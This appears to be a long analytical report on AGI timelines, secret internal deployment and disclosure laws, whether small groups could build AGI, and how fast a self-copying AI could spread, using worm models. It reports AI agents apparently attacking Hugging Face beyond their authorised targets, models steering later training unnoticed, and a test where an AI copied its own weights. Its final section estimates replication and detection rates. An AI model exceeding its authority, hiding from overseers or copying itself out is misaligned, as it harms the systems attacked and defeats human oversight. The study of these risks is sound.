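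Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, took a similar view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic descriptions of the games, which he had argued for years AI would need to do. But he said the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He responded more sharply to Huang's announcement, complaining of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

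At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2027. They range from following the plot of a new film to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. Three days later, according to Diario TI, he thought Astra might manage one or two. Some of these tasks are beyond almost every human, so an AI could fail them and still do most people's work.

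| Who | What counts as general AI | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 charter | A highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Brockman thinks so |
| ARC Prize | Acquires any skill a human can, as efficiently | The foundation doesn't claim so |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ten demanding tasks | One or two of the ten, perhaps |
| Huang, earlier in 2026 | An agent that makes a briefly successful billion-dollar app | He thought earlier AI already did |

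The argument is older than Astra. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered an essay in *Nature* that claimed general AI was already here. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that others have weakened it to mean high test scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work. In their view, language models only approximate intelligence statistically. This objection matters less if we judge intelligence by behaviour, as Chalmers does, and ask only what work a system can do.

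By that standard, Astra still seems to fall short. Wu reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which imitates office procedures, and 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks. These are only two tests, but a system that could do nearly all intellectual work would probably score higher on them.

Wu also describes how Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects general AI to blend into existing economic growth so smoothly that nobody will be able to identify the turning point, even afterwards. If he is right, people could still disagree about whether general AI exists long after it has started doing much of their work.

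### What happens before release

All of these people were arguing about a model that OpenAI had announced. The company's staff had been able to use it earlier. A developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without releasing it, is called internal deployment.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, examined companies' internal use of their AI models in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It is especially concerned about companies using their best models to do AI research. A model that speeds up research helps to produce a better one, which speeds up research further. The company may keep such a model to itself because it is worth more for research than for sale. Outsiders would then see only the older models on sale, and might not notice that progress inside the company had sped up.

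Apollo sees two main dangers in this. A model with goals of its own might influence how the company trains later models, without the staff noticing. Or the company might keep control of its models and gain so much economic or political power that nobody could restrain it. In either case, governments would have little time to respond, because they would not know what was happening.

Even an ordinary delay before release can hide a lot of progress from the public, and it hides more when AI is improving faster. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, seven months later. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every seven months, by the end of such a delay the company's internal systems can do tasks twice as long as the public ones can. If it doubles every four months, they can do tasks about 3.4 times as long.

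OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts are a recent example. They came from a model that nobody outside the company could buy or test independently. Mathematicians could check the proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof might contain errors. But outsiders couldn't tell from the manuscripts how many problems the model had failed to solve, how much help it had received or what else it could do. OpenAI chose to make the results public, but it could have kept them secret.

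Companies have less reason to publicise bad news. OpenAI learned of an incident involving access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government only weeks later. That is a long delay for a government that might need to secure its systems.

Developers do not always know first, either. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. A company running thousands of agents can't review everything they do, so its managers could miss an important sign even if they were willing to report it.

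At a launch, outsiders also get their information largely from the developer. After the launch, OpenAI revised five of the figures it had published for Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Marcus complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had been given an early look at the model. OpenAI reported that in a new test, inspired by the Hugging Face attack, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, whereas an earlier model had done so 48% of the time. The result is less reassuring because OpenAI designed and ran the test itself.

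### What the law makes developers reveal

Several laws now require AI companies to tell governments more than they otherwise might.

| Law | In force from | What developers have to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
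| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours |

Under the EU AI Act, a company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the compute threshold. The Commission could therefore hear about a large model before its training ends. The company also has to test the model for severe risks and try to reduce them. But these duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses purely for its own research, which is the kind that worries Apollo.

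SB 53 deals with internal deployment more directly. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally. They also have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so state officials may learn of a risk that the public doesn't know about. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

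Its definition of an incident is also narrow. It includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If an AI agent got into a government website and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it. Companies would report incidents to officials in California or Brussels, but neither law would require them to tell Australia.

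New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office to oversee large developers. The 72 hours begin when a company determines that an incident has happened, so a slow investigation can still delay the report. Illinois legislators have taken up the same problem in a bill, SB 315.

These laws would give the least warning about a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. A company that kept to such a plan would have no model on the European market and might have too little revenue to face the strictest duties in California and New York. A developer could also stay below the compute thresholds by finding a much more efficient method, which is how a new paradigm might begin. The EU law exempts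 military systems. A Chinese company that did no business in Europe or America would have little reason to report anything to either.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026, could fill some of these gaps. They could test models before release and see how staff were using them. They could also check whether a company that claimed to have paused a training run had done so.

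How much warning AI evaluators give will depend on the terms they work under. American nuclear power plants have resident inspectors who work for and report to the government. An AI evaluator who was under contract to the company and had signed a confidentiality agreement might know that general AI existed but be unable to tell anyone. Evaluators would also need to see the models that matter most, including those the company never plans to sell.

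Evaluators might disagree about what they had seen, as Brockman and ARC Prize disagree about Astra. It would help to decide beforehand what they should report, in terms that don't depend on anyone's definition of general AI. For example, a company could agree that its evaluators will tell the government as soon as a model completes a month-long research project without help. This would resemble the kind of alarm Grace says people could build.

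But the promises are voluntary and bind only the companies that made them. If another company or a government laboratory built general AI first, evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would probably find out when everyone else did.

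## Could any research group build it, or only the largest?

Embedded evaluators and reporting laws would probably miss a general AI that a small, unwatched group built first. Most AI safety researchers think such a group has almost no chance of building one first. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* makes the strongest current case against this view.

People who say that any group could build general AI may mean that a small group could build it first, or that many groups could build it soon after someone else had. Catching up is much easier than being first, and much of the evidence people offer for small groups is about catching up.

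### The case for a small group

Byrnes thinks the cortex, the human brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units, and that this method explains most of human intelligence. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. Yet that design let people invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so he concludes that a very different and much more powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

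If such a method existed, companies seeking profit might already have found it. Byrnes concedes that valuable breakthroughs rarely arrive years later than they could have, but he gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize, might still turn out to have a short proof. These examples show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time. They are weaker evidence about AI, because companies spend billions of dollars a year trying to improve AI, far more than anyone spent trying to improve suitcases.

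He guesses that his new kind of AI would need about one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, to run at human speed and even to learn everything from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²². In practice, he expects researchers to use ten or so data-centre chips and finish in perhaps a couple of weeks. These figures are roughly consistent, since ten chips that each do 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would need 23 days at full use.

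Byrnes guesses that once the new method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of work. Fifteen people could do thirty person-years of work in two years. He reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress. He expects this stage to take two years at most, and thinks a single training run might complete it within a week. Before it did anything impressive, the method would look like an obscure academic hobby. Once it was known and developed, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence.

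| Step | Byrnes's figure | Does he argue for it in the essay? |
|---|---|---|
| A far better learning method exists | None | Yes, from the human brain |
| Language models will never become superintelligent | None | No, he says he won't argue for it there |
| The new method needs very little compute | One gaming GPU | No, he refers readers to an earlier essay |
| Little work separates "seemingly irrelevant" from superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years | Yes, though he calls the figure a guess |
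| The gap is short | 0 to 2 years | Yes, mainly from the previous two steps |
| Many groups could then do it | Tens of thousands | Only by relying on the compute figure |

The number of groups therefore depends on a step that Byrnes doesn't defend in the essay. It is also the number of groups that could use the method after somebody had worked it out. Byrnes doesn't expect the discovery to be easy, and notes that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex without success.

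### Why so little work might remain

The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years seems very low compared with language models, which needed years of improvements by thousands of people. Byrnes replies that language models are a special case because they get most of their ability by imitating human writing. Imitation makes them useful early, but he thinks it also keeps them near the level of existing human knowledge. People learn differently. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language without having one to copy.

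He prefers to compare his future AI with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to play as well as a skilled person took a lot of work, but making it much better than any person took very little more. By analogy, an AI that reached human understanding without copying it should be able to keep improving. Its developers could also give it more artificial neurons, run it faster or make copies that shared what they learned.

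Christiano's view of gradual progress suggests that developers would use extra speed, size and copying to make up for their AI's weaknesses before it reached human level, so none of these would be left to produce a sudden leap. Byrnes answers that this can't be true of everything that improves an AI. For progress to be slow, some particular obstacle would have to be slow to remove, leaving the new AI good enough to impress people but short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of such an obstacle. He adds that if researchers did get stuck, they could consult some 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain.

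In a note added in July 2026, he argues that it's somewhat misleading to say, as many people do, that a long series of improvements has made language models enormously more efficient. To the extent that it's true, he thinks the gains came from language models' reliance on huge amounts of data and compute, and so wouldn't apply to a brain-like AI.

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the first version of a new method might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and that researchers might take years to make it as efficient as the brain. He observes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet developing them took many years of research. He expects somebody to automate much of AI research on a large cluster of chips more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on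 a gaming GPU.

This objection matters a great deal for small groups. Even if Byrnes is right that the finished method will need only 2 × 10²² FLOP, a version a thousand times less efficient would need as much as GPT-4 did. Byrnes expects researchers to make the easy gains in efficiency early, while the method still looks irrelevant, because nobody wants to wait a year for a result. That is plausible for people who have only ten chips, but if the early version does nothing impressive at that scale, they may not know that it is worth improving, and a company that tried it on ten thousand chips would find out first.

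The AlphaZero comparison also favours small groups less than it seems to. Greenblatt notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much compute, if developers adapted the program properly at each level. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's practice games.

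### How much compute does a brain use?

In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed estimates of how much compute would match the human brain. One method starts by counting the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons, at roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Carlsmith compared this with other methods and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second was more likely than not to be enough. He gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

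Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second does about 10²⁴ in that time. A leading data-centre chip can also do about 10¹⁵ a second. A thousand of them at full speed would match the brain's total in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs often get less than half of that speed, so a month would be more realistic.

| Brain's compute per second | Total over 30 years | Time for 1,000 chips at full use |
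|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 3 hours |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 days |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 years |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP | 32,000 years |

Byrnes's training figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP would correspond to a brain that does about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP a second. That is within Carlsmith's main range, but near the bottom and only a fiftieth of the middle estimate. At roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, a gaming GPU would take several years to do that much training and about three centuries to do 10²⁴ FLOP.

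Memory could be a bigger problem than speed. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100,000 gigabytes. The best gaming GPUs have about 32 gigabytes. A single GPU would be enough only if most synapses store nothing that an AI needs, or if a computer can store the same knowledge far more compactly. Either may be true, but we can't find out by counting FLOP.

Still, the amount of compute in the middle estimate is no longer expensive. In the same discussion, Greenblatt estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, another rough figure for a human lifetime, cost about $200,000, and he expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years. Thousands of universities and companies could afford that. The largest training runs already use far more compute. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, or 500 human lifetimes by the middle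 estimate.

Companies have spent several hundred lifetimes' worth of compute on one model without clearly producing general AI. This supports Byrnes's view that they lack the right method, which a group with only one brain's worth of compute would lack too. The estimate covers the calculation a brain may do while it learns, but leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that repeating all the computation of evolution would take around 10⁴¹ FLOP, far more than any computer can perform.

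Researchers probably don't need to repeat evolution's search, but they do have to experiment. At Greenblatt's price, one attempt at the lifetime scale would cost only $200,000, but a thousand failed attempts would cost $200 million. A small group could make most of its attempts much smaller if small versions showed which ideas were promising. Large companies also spend heavily on the search. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, most of it on experiments and other research rather than the final training of released models.

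### Could a small group do it unnoticed?

One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that it left out the cost of testing. AlphaZero could play millions of practice games cheaply because the rules of Go determine who has won. No such rule determines whether an AI has run a business well or found a useful drug. Developers have to let the AI act in the world and wait for results, which takes money and may be hard to do in secret.

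Byrnes replied that a superintelligence wouldn't need to know everything in advance, because it could read about an unfamiliar subject such as cryptocurrency, experiment with the code and become an expert within a day. His reply works best for subjects an AI can learn from text and software. A small group could also test its system cheaply on old exams, programming tasks and mathematical problems. Testing it as a chemist or a company manager would be more expensive and harder to hide. But a group working on an obscure method might not need to hide if nobody thought its work was worth watching.

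Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, using less compute than 32 leading data-centre chips and before any larger group had built powerful AI. His estimate assumes that other groups don't deliberately hold back for long. It covers only the most extreme version of the scenario, since Byrnes allows the transition to take up to two years. Greenblatt thinks increases in compute might start to bring much larger gains near human level, moving AI quickly through the human range, but he would expect this to take months, or perhaps weeks, rather than days.

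Greenblatt also counts the large investment in AI as evidence against the small-group view. People who expected gradual progress predicted large investments along the way, while the small-group view had no clear implication for investment. He thinks this should shift the odds against the small-group view by about two to one. Someone who had given the view a 50% chance would lower it to 33%, but someone who had given it 90% would lower it only to 82%.

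### Large companies can use new ideas too

Even if general AI needs a new paradigm, a large company might still build it first. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that doubts about language models give little reason to expect a long delay. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, appeared nine years ago, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more. Modern deep learning is about sixteen years old, which suggests an advance on that scale in about another sixteen.

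Under one version of the rule, the chance of a new advance within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*), where *a* is the number of years since the last one. With *a* = 9, the chance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. With *a* = 16, the chance within five years is 5/21, or about 24%. These results match Alexander's figures of a 25% chance within three to five years.

The rule is very rough, and its answer depends heavily on which past advance one chooses. Alexander lists the first AI to reason step by step before answering as a landmark of 2024. If the next advance only needs to be that important, the rule gives a median wait of two years. If it has to be as important as the invention of neural networks in the 1950s, the median wait is about seventy years. His argument does at least show that needing a new paradigm doesn't guarantee that we have plenty of time.

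He thinks developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. They now have the data centres, so a company willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. If language models stopped improving, he expects companies would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already knew about, and then progress would return to its earlier pace.

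Byrnes expects the researchers working on new methods to publish their ideas and code openly. Large companies could then read this work as easily as anyone else, but they might ignore it because language models are making money and a new method would look worse at first. Alexander himself says that companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. This gives a small group some chance of a lead, but the lead would have to last until the method was nearly finished. If Greenblatt is right that the first working version will need a lot of compute, the group would have to find a rich partner before then.

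Several researchers have left leading companies to pursue other approaches with billions of dollars, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Some want AI to learn a model of the physical world, and others want it to learn purely by trial and error. Sutskever described the new period as an age of research again, "just with big computers". He may be wrong about what general AI needs, but his remark suggests that the people best placed to look for a new method plan to use much more computing power than a gaming GPU provides.

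The established companies are also looking for new methods. Marcus reports in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that Altman said he bets there is another architecture to find that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on earlier networks. Altman suggested using AI to help search for it. If that works, the companies with the best AI and the most chips will have an advantage in finding new methods too.

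### What small groups have achieved

Small teams have made major advances in AI before. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition, on two gaming GPUs in about six days. In 2017 eight people, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer. Their largest model took three and a half days to train on eight chips. Both results support Byrnes's claim that a few people can find an important method with little compute. But neither system was close to general AI, and others had to make the transformer far larger before it could write an essay.

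More recent successes are less independent than they look. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many people when it reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. That figure covered only the rental of 2,048 chips at an assumed price, not earlier research or failed experiments. DeepSeek was small compared with Google, but it had the backing of a successful hedge fund that had been buying AI chips for years.

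DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI, a larger company, had shown with o1 that the approach worked. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later said they hadn't done so deliberately for R1, though the web pages used to train V3, the model R1 was built on, contained text written by other companies' models.

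The best recent evidence for independent work comes from very small "recursive" networks, which repeatedly improve their own answers. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal built one with only 7 million weights. She reported that it scored 45% on the first ARC-AGI test and 8% on the second, beating several leading language models of the time that had more than 10,000 times as many weights. She trained it on puzzles, not on another model's answers. But it could solve only the kind of puzzle it had trained on, with separate training needed for Sudoku and mazes, and it couldn't read a sentence. This shows that a clever method can save a huge amount of compute on a narrow task, but we don't know whether the same is possible for nearly all intellectual work.

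In January 2026, a system built by Johan Land, an independent developer, scored about 73% on the second ARC-AGI test, compared with about 54% for the best version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by itself. Land's system combined many attempts and ways of solving each puzzle, but it relied on GPT-5.2 to do the reasoning, and he was nowhere near able to build a comparable model on his own.

| Small group's result | Main resources | Did it rest on a frontier lab's model? |
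|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | Thousands of chips and a hedge fund's money | Disputed, but it followed OpenAI's approach |
| Jolicoeur-Martineau's recursive network | A few chips for a few days | No, but it solved only certain puzzles |
| Land's ARC-AGI-2 system | Paid access to existing models | Yes |

A system like Land's suggests that a small group might take the last step to general AI by adding a clever program to a model that cost someone else billions, a possibility Byrnes's argument leaves out. The group wouldn't need its own data centre for training. The lab that made the model would probably notice the same improvement before long. If the lab hosted the model itself, it could also cut off the group's access, but it couldn't do that with an open-weight model.

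### Being first and catching up

Small groups can already run AI that only the largest companies could build a short time ago. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models overall on its index. It had also found that models small enough for one gaming GPU matched the leading models of roughly six to twelve months earlier on several tests. These are only averages over tests, but if general AI followed the same pattern, other groups would soon have it too.

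Most small groups would download these models rather than train them. Companies with large budgets train the best open-weight models, and they could stop releasing the weights. We can therefore use the lag to estimate how soon a small group might *have* general AI. To estimate how soon it could *train* its own, we need to know how quickly training gets cheaper.

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute needed for a language model of a given quality was halving about every eight months, which is almost a threefold reduction each year. If the first general AI costs $1 billion to train, and better methods divide that cost by 3 every year, it would fall to $1 million in about 6.3 years. Some more recent estimates of the yearly reduction are larger, and if the cost were divided by 16 every year, it would take about 2.5 years.

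Cheaper chips would shorten the wait. Greenblatt forecasts a fall from $200,000 to $30,000 in five years, which would make the same calculation about 1.46 times cheaper each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this would cut the cost from $1 billion to $1 million in about 4.7 years.

But past averages may not apply to small groups. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested many of the improvements behind the trend and found that most of the gains they could explain came from methods that help large models more than small ones. Progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. A group with a million dollars might therefore have to wait longer than the calculation suggests. Byrnes's new paradigm could also break the trend, in which case nobody would have to wait for the cost to fall.

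The programmer David Wu's Go program, KataGo, is an example of how catching up works. In 2019, two years after DeepMind announced AlphaZero, Wu trained KataGo on fewer than thirty GPUs in 19 days. It surpassed a Facebook program that had used about fifty times as much computing. Wu added good ideas of his own, but he also knew from DeepMind's published work that learning through self-play would succeed, so he didn't have to spend years finding out which approach to try.

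Only a few companies and governments could build general AI if it cost $1 billion, but thousands of groups could if it cost $1 million. Restraint would be much harder to maintain among that many groups, as the earlier calculation shows. The first builder could slow the spread by keeping its method and weights secret, though rivals would still learn that general AI was possible. It could also use the years before the price fell to improve its own system, agree on rules with other governments or strengthen defences against misuse. If Byrnes is right about the compute, it would have only as long as the method stayed secret.

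## How fast could a self-copying AI spread over the internet?

Keeping the method secret would barely help the first builder if the AI copied itself onto other people's computers. Yudkowsky imagined an AI expanding onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, and at least one ordinary program has spread about that fast. Whether a general AI could do the same depends on how long each copy takes to make another and how many computers could run it.

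### Hardware overhang

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute considered what would happen if the software for general AI took much longer to develop than the hardware. By the time somebody finished the software, the world would have a large stock of cheap computers able to run it, which they called a computing overhang. Making another AI only requires copying a file, so there might soon be more AIs than people. Bostrom discussed the same idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under its more common name, hardware overhang, as one reason AI might pass quickly from human level to superintelligence.

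Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips used for training could run many copies. Suppose a company takes 90 days to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 took. Its chips must do about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. A model that uses a trillion weights for every token needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹³ a second if it writes ten tokens a second. The same chips could therefore run up to about 130,000 copies at that speed, though probably fewer, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training.

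*Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* is an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter. One participant, in line with Christiano's view of gradual progress, doubted that developers would leave cheap hardware unused until AI reached human level. Another suggested that weaker AIs might be unable to use the extra hardware at all, but admitted that the sudden change would then need an explanation. The second participant also noted that a human-level AI could earn or steal money to get more computers, and thought this would matter for a few people in a basement but not for a huge government project.

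That distinction seems right, since large companies already keep their chips busy with current models, whereas an AI built on ten chips could gain enormously by spreading. If Byrnes is right that general AI needs only about one gaming GPU, the overhang would include millions of home computers. The size of the overhang limits how many copies could run, but it doesn't determine how quickly they could reach those machines.

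### How a worm grows

The best evidence on speed comes from worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by copying themselves. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, describe their growth with an equation that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. If *N* machines are vulnerable and *I* of them are infected, then

d*I*/d*t* = β*I* × (*N* − *I*)/*N*

Here β is the number of vulnerable machines that each infected machine reaches per unit of time, including those already infected. The rate of new infections is therefore β times the number of infected machines times the share of vulnerable machines still uninfected. At first that share is close to 1, so the worm spreads exponentially, and the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/β units of time. Once half the vulnerable machines are infected, half of the machines the worm reaches already have it. At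 90%, each infected machine produces new infections at a tenth of the original rate.

The infected share therefore follows an S-curve, 1/(1 + *e*^(−β(*t* − *T*))), where *T* is the time when half the vulnerable machines are infected. If there are 100,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that starts on one takes about ten doubling times to reach 1,000. It takes another 6.6 to reach 50,000 and another 6.6 to reach 99,000.

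A worm that picks internet addresses at random wastes most of its attempts on addresses with nothing to infect. There are 2³² IPv4 addresses, so if *N* machines are vulnerable and each copy of the worm tries *r* addresses a second, each copy reaches a vulnerable machine an average of β = *rN*/2³² times a second. Halving the number of vulnerable machines therefore slows the spread as much as halving the rate of attempts.

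A real outbreak can spread much faster than average if the worm happens to find a few vulnerable machines early. Moore and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red, which infected about 360,000 machines in 2001. After four hours, the worm had reached 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80% in the fastest few runs.

### The Morris and Slammer worms

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first well-known internet worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. It reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers within hours, according to the investigative agency of the US Congress (GAO, 1989). Going from one infected computer to 6,000 takes between 12 and 13 doublings, so if this took ten hours, the number of infected computers doubled about every 50 minutes on average.

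People noticed the Morris worm quickly because it kept copying itself onto machines until they slowed down or stopped working. Many sites reported it within an hour. University computer experts did most of the work of stopping it, and most sites were free of it after two days. Normal activities still suffered for many days, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991).

Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, and it reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It had no destructive instructions, but its heavy traffic caused flight cancellations and put cash machines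 out of action.

At its initial rate, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 90% of 75,000 in less than three minutes. It took longer because its copies filled the available connections and interfered with each other. Many network managers were blocking its traffic within an hour, but Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, point out that even the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. It stopped spreading because it ran out of new machines to infect. Microsoft had published a fix months earlier, but the owners of the infected machines hadn't installed it.

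### Copying a file of many gigabytes

Slammer spread quickly in large part because it was small. At 376 bytes, the program was shorter than most paragraphs, so every attempt to infect a computer could carry a complete copy. An AI also has to copy its weights. The size of the weights file in bytes is the number of weights times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers often round the weights to fewer bits, which saves space but usually reduces quality a little.

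A model with 27 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 13.5 gigabytes, about 36 million times the size of Slammer. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). In a recent experiment by Palisade Research, an AI copied its own weights to another test machine. The file was about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

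| What has to travel | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, with its address label | 404 bytes | 0.00003 seconds | Under a millionth of a second |
| 27 billion weights at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | 11 seconds |
| The model in Palisade's test | 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 95 seconds |
| A trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 22 hours | 13 minutes |

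A good home connection may download at 100 megabits a second, but many upload much more slowly, and a transfer can go no faster than the slower end allows. Data centres often have links of 10 gigabits a second or more. A very large model could therefore move quickly between two data centres, though few other places could run it.

If each copy constantly sends the file to one new machine after another, the number of copies can double in the time one transfer takes. At 100 megabits a second, the 13.5-gigabyte model would go from one copy to 100,000 in about five hours, and the terabyte model would take 15 days. Sending to several machines at once wouldn't be faster, because the transfers would share the same connection.

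These figures leave out the time the AI needs to gain control of each machine, which may be much longer. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues report that an experimental worm driven by a model small enough for one GPU took about five days to reach half of a test network. They say it was slower than ordinary worms because it had to query its model hundreds of times for each target, and they expect faster chips and more efficient models to speed it up.

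An AI agent can also run on a model that a company hosts. It would then have to copy only its instructions and notes, which might be no larger than a few emails, so transfer time would hardly matter. But every copy would depend on the company, which could cut them all off at once.

### Finding a machine that can run it

A machine that receives the file may still be too slow to use it. To write each token, a computer running a simple network has to read all of the model's weights from memory. A gaming GPU that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second can therefore write at most about 74 tokens a second for one user with a 13.5-gigabyte model. An ordinary computer that reads 50 gigabytes a second could write fewer than four. That may be enough to answer a question slowly, but an agent that needs to write hundreds of thousands of tokens could take more than a day.

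The terabyte model wouldn't fit on any gaming GPU. Just holding the weights would take 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or eight with 141 gigabytes. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes them faster, but they still need memory for the rest.

These requirements reduce the final number of copies and slow the spread. Suppose a flaw exposes 360,000 machines, about as many as Code Red infected, and 1 in 100 can run the small model while 1 in 10,000 can run the large one. The spread would level off at 3,600 copies of the small model or 36 of the large one. If the AI searched at random, it would also take 100 or 10,000 times as long to find each suitable machine as a worm that could use all of them. I made up these shares for illustration. The real ones would depend on the flaw, because a flaw in data-centre software would expose far more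 powerful machines than one in cheap cameras.

Counting copies can also lead us to underestimate what an AI could do. A server can handle many requests at once with a single set of weights, so one copy on a powerful machine might act as dozens of agents. It might also control machines too small to run it, which wouldn't count as copies.

Owners are more likely to notice a large model. A server with eight leading chips can use around 10 kilowatts, as much as several homes. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, losing the use of all eight costs the owner $480 a day. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that a system as powerful as Mythos needed too many resources to feasibly copy itself at present.

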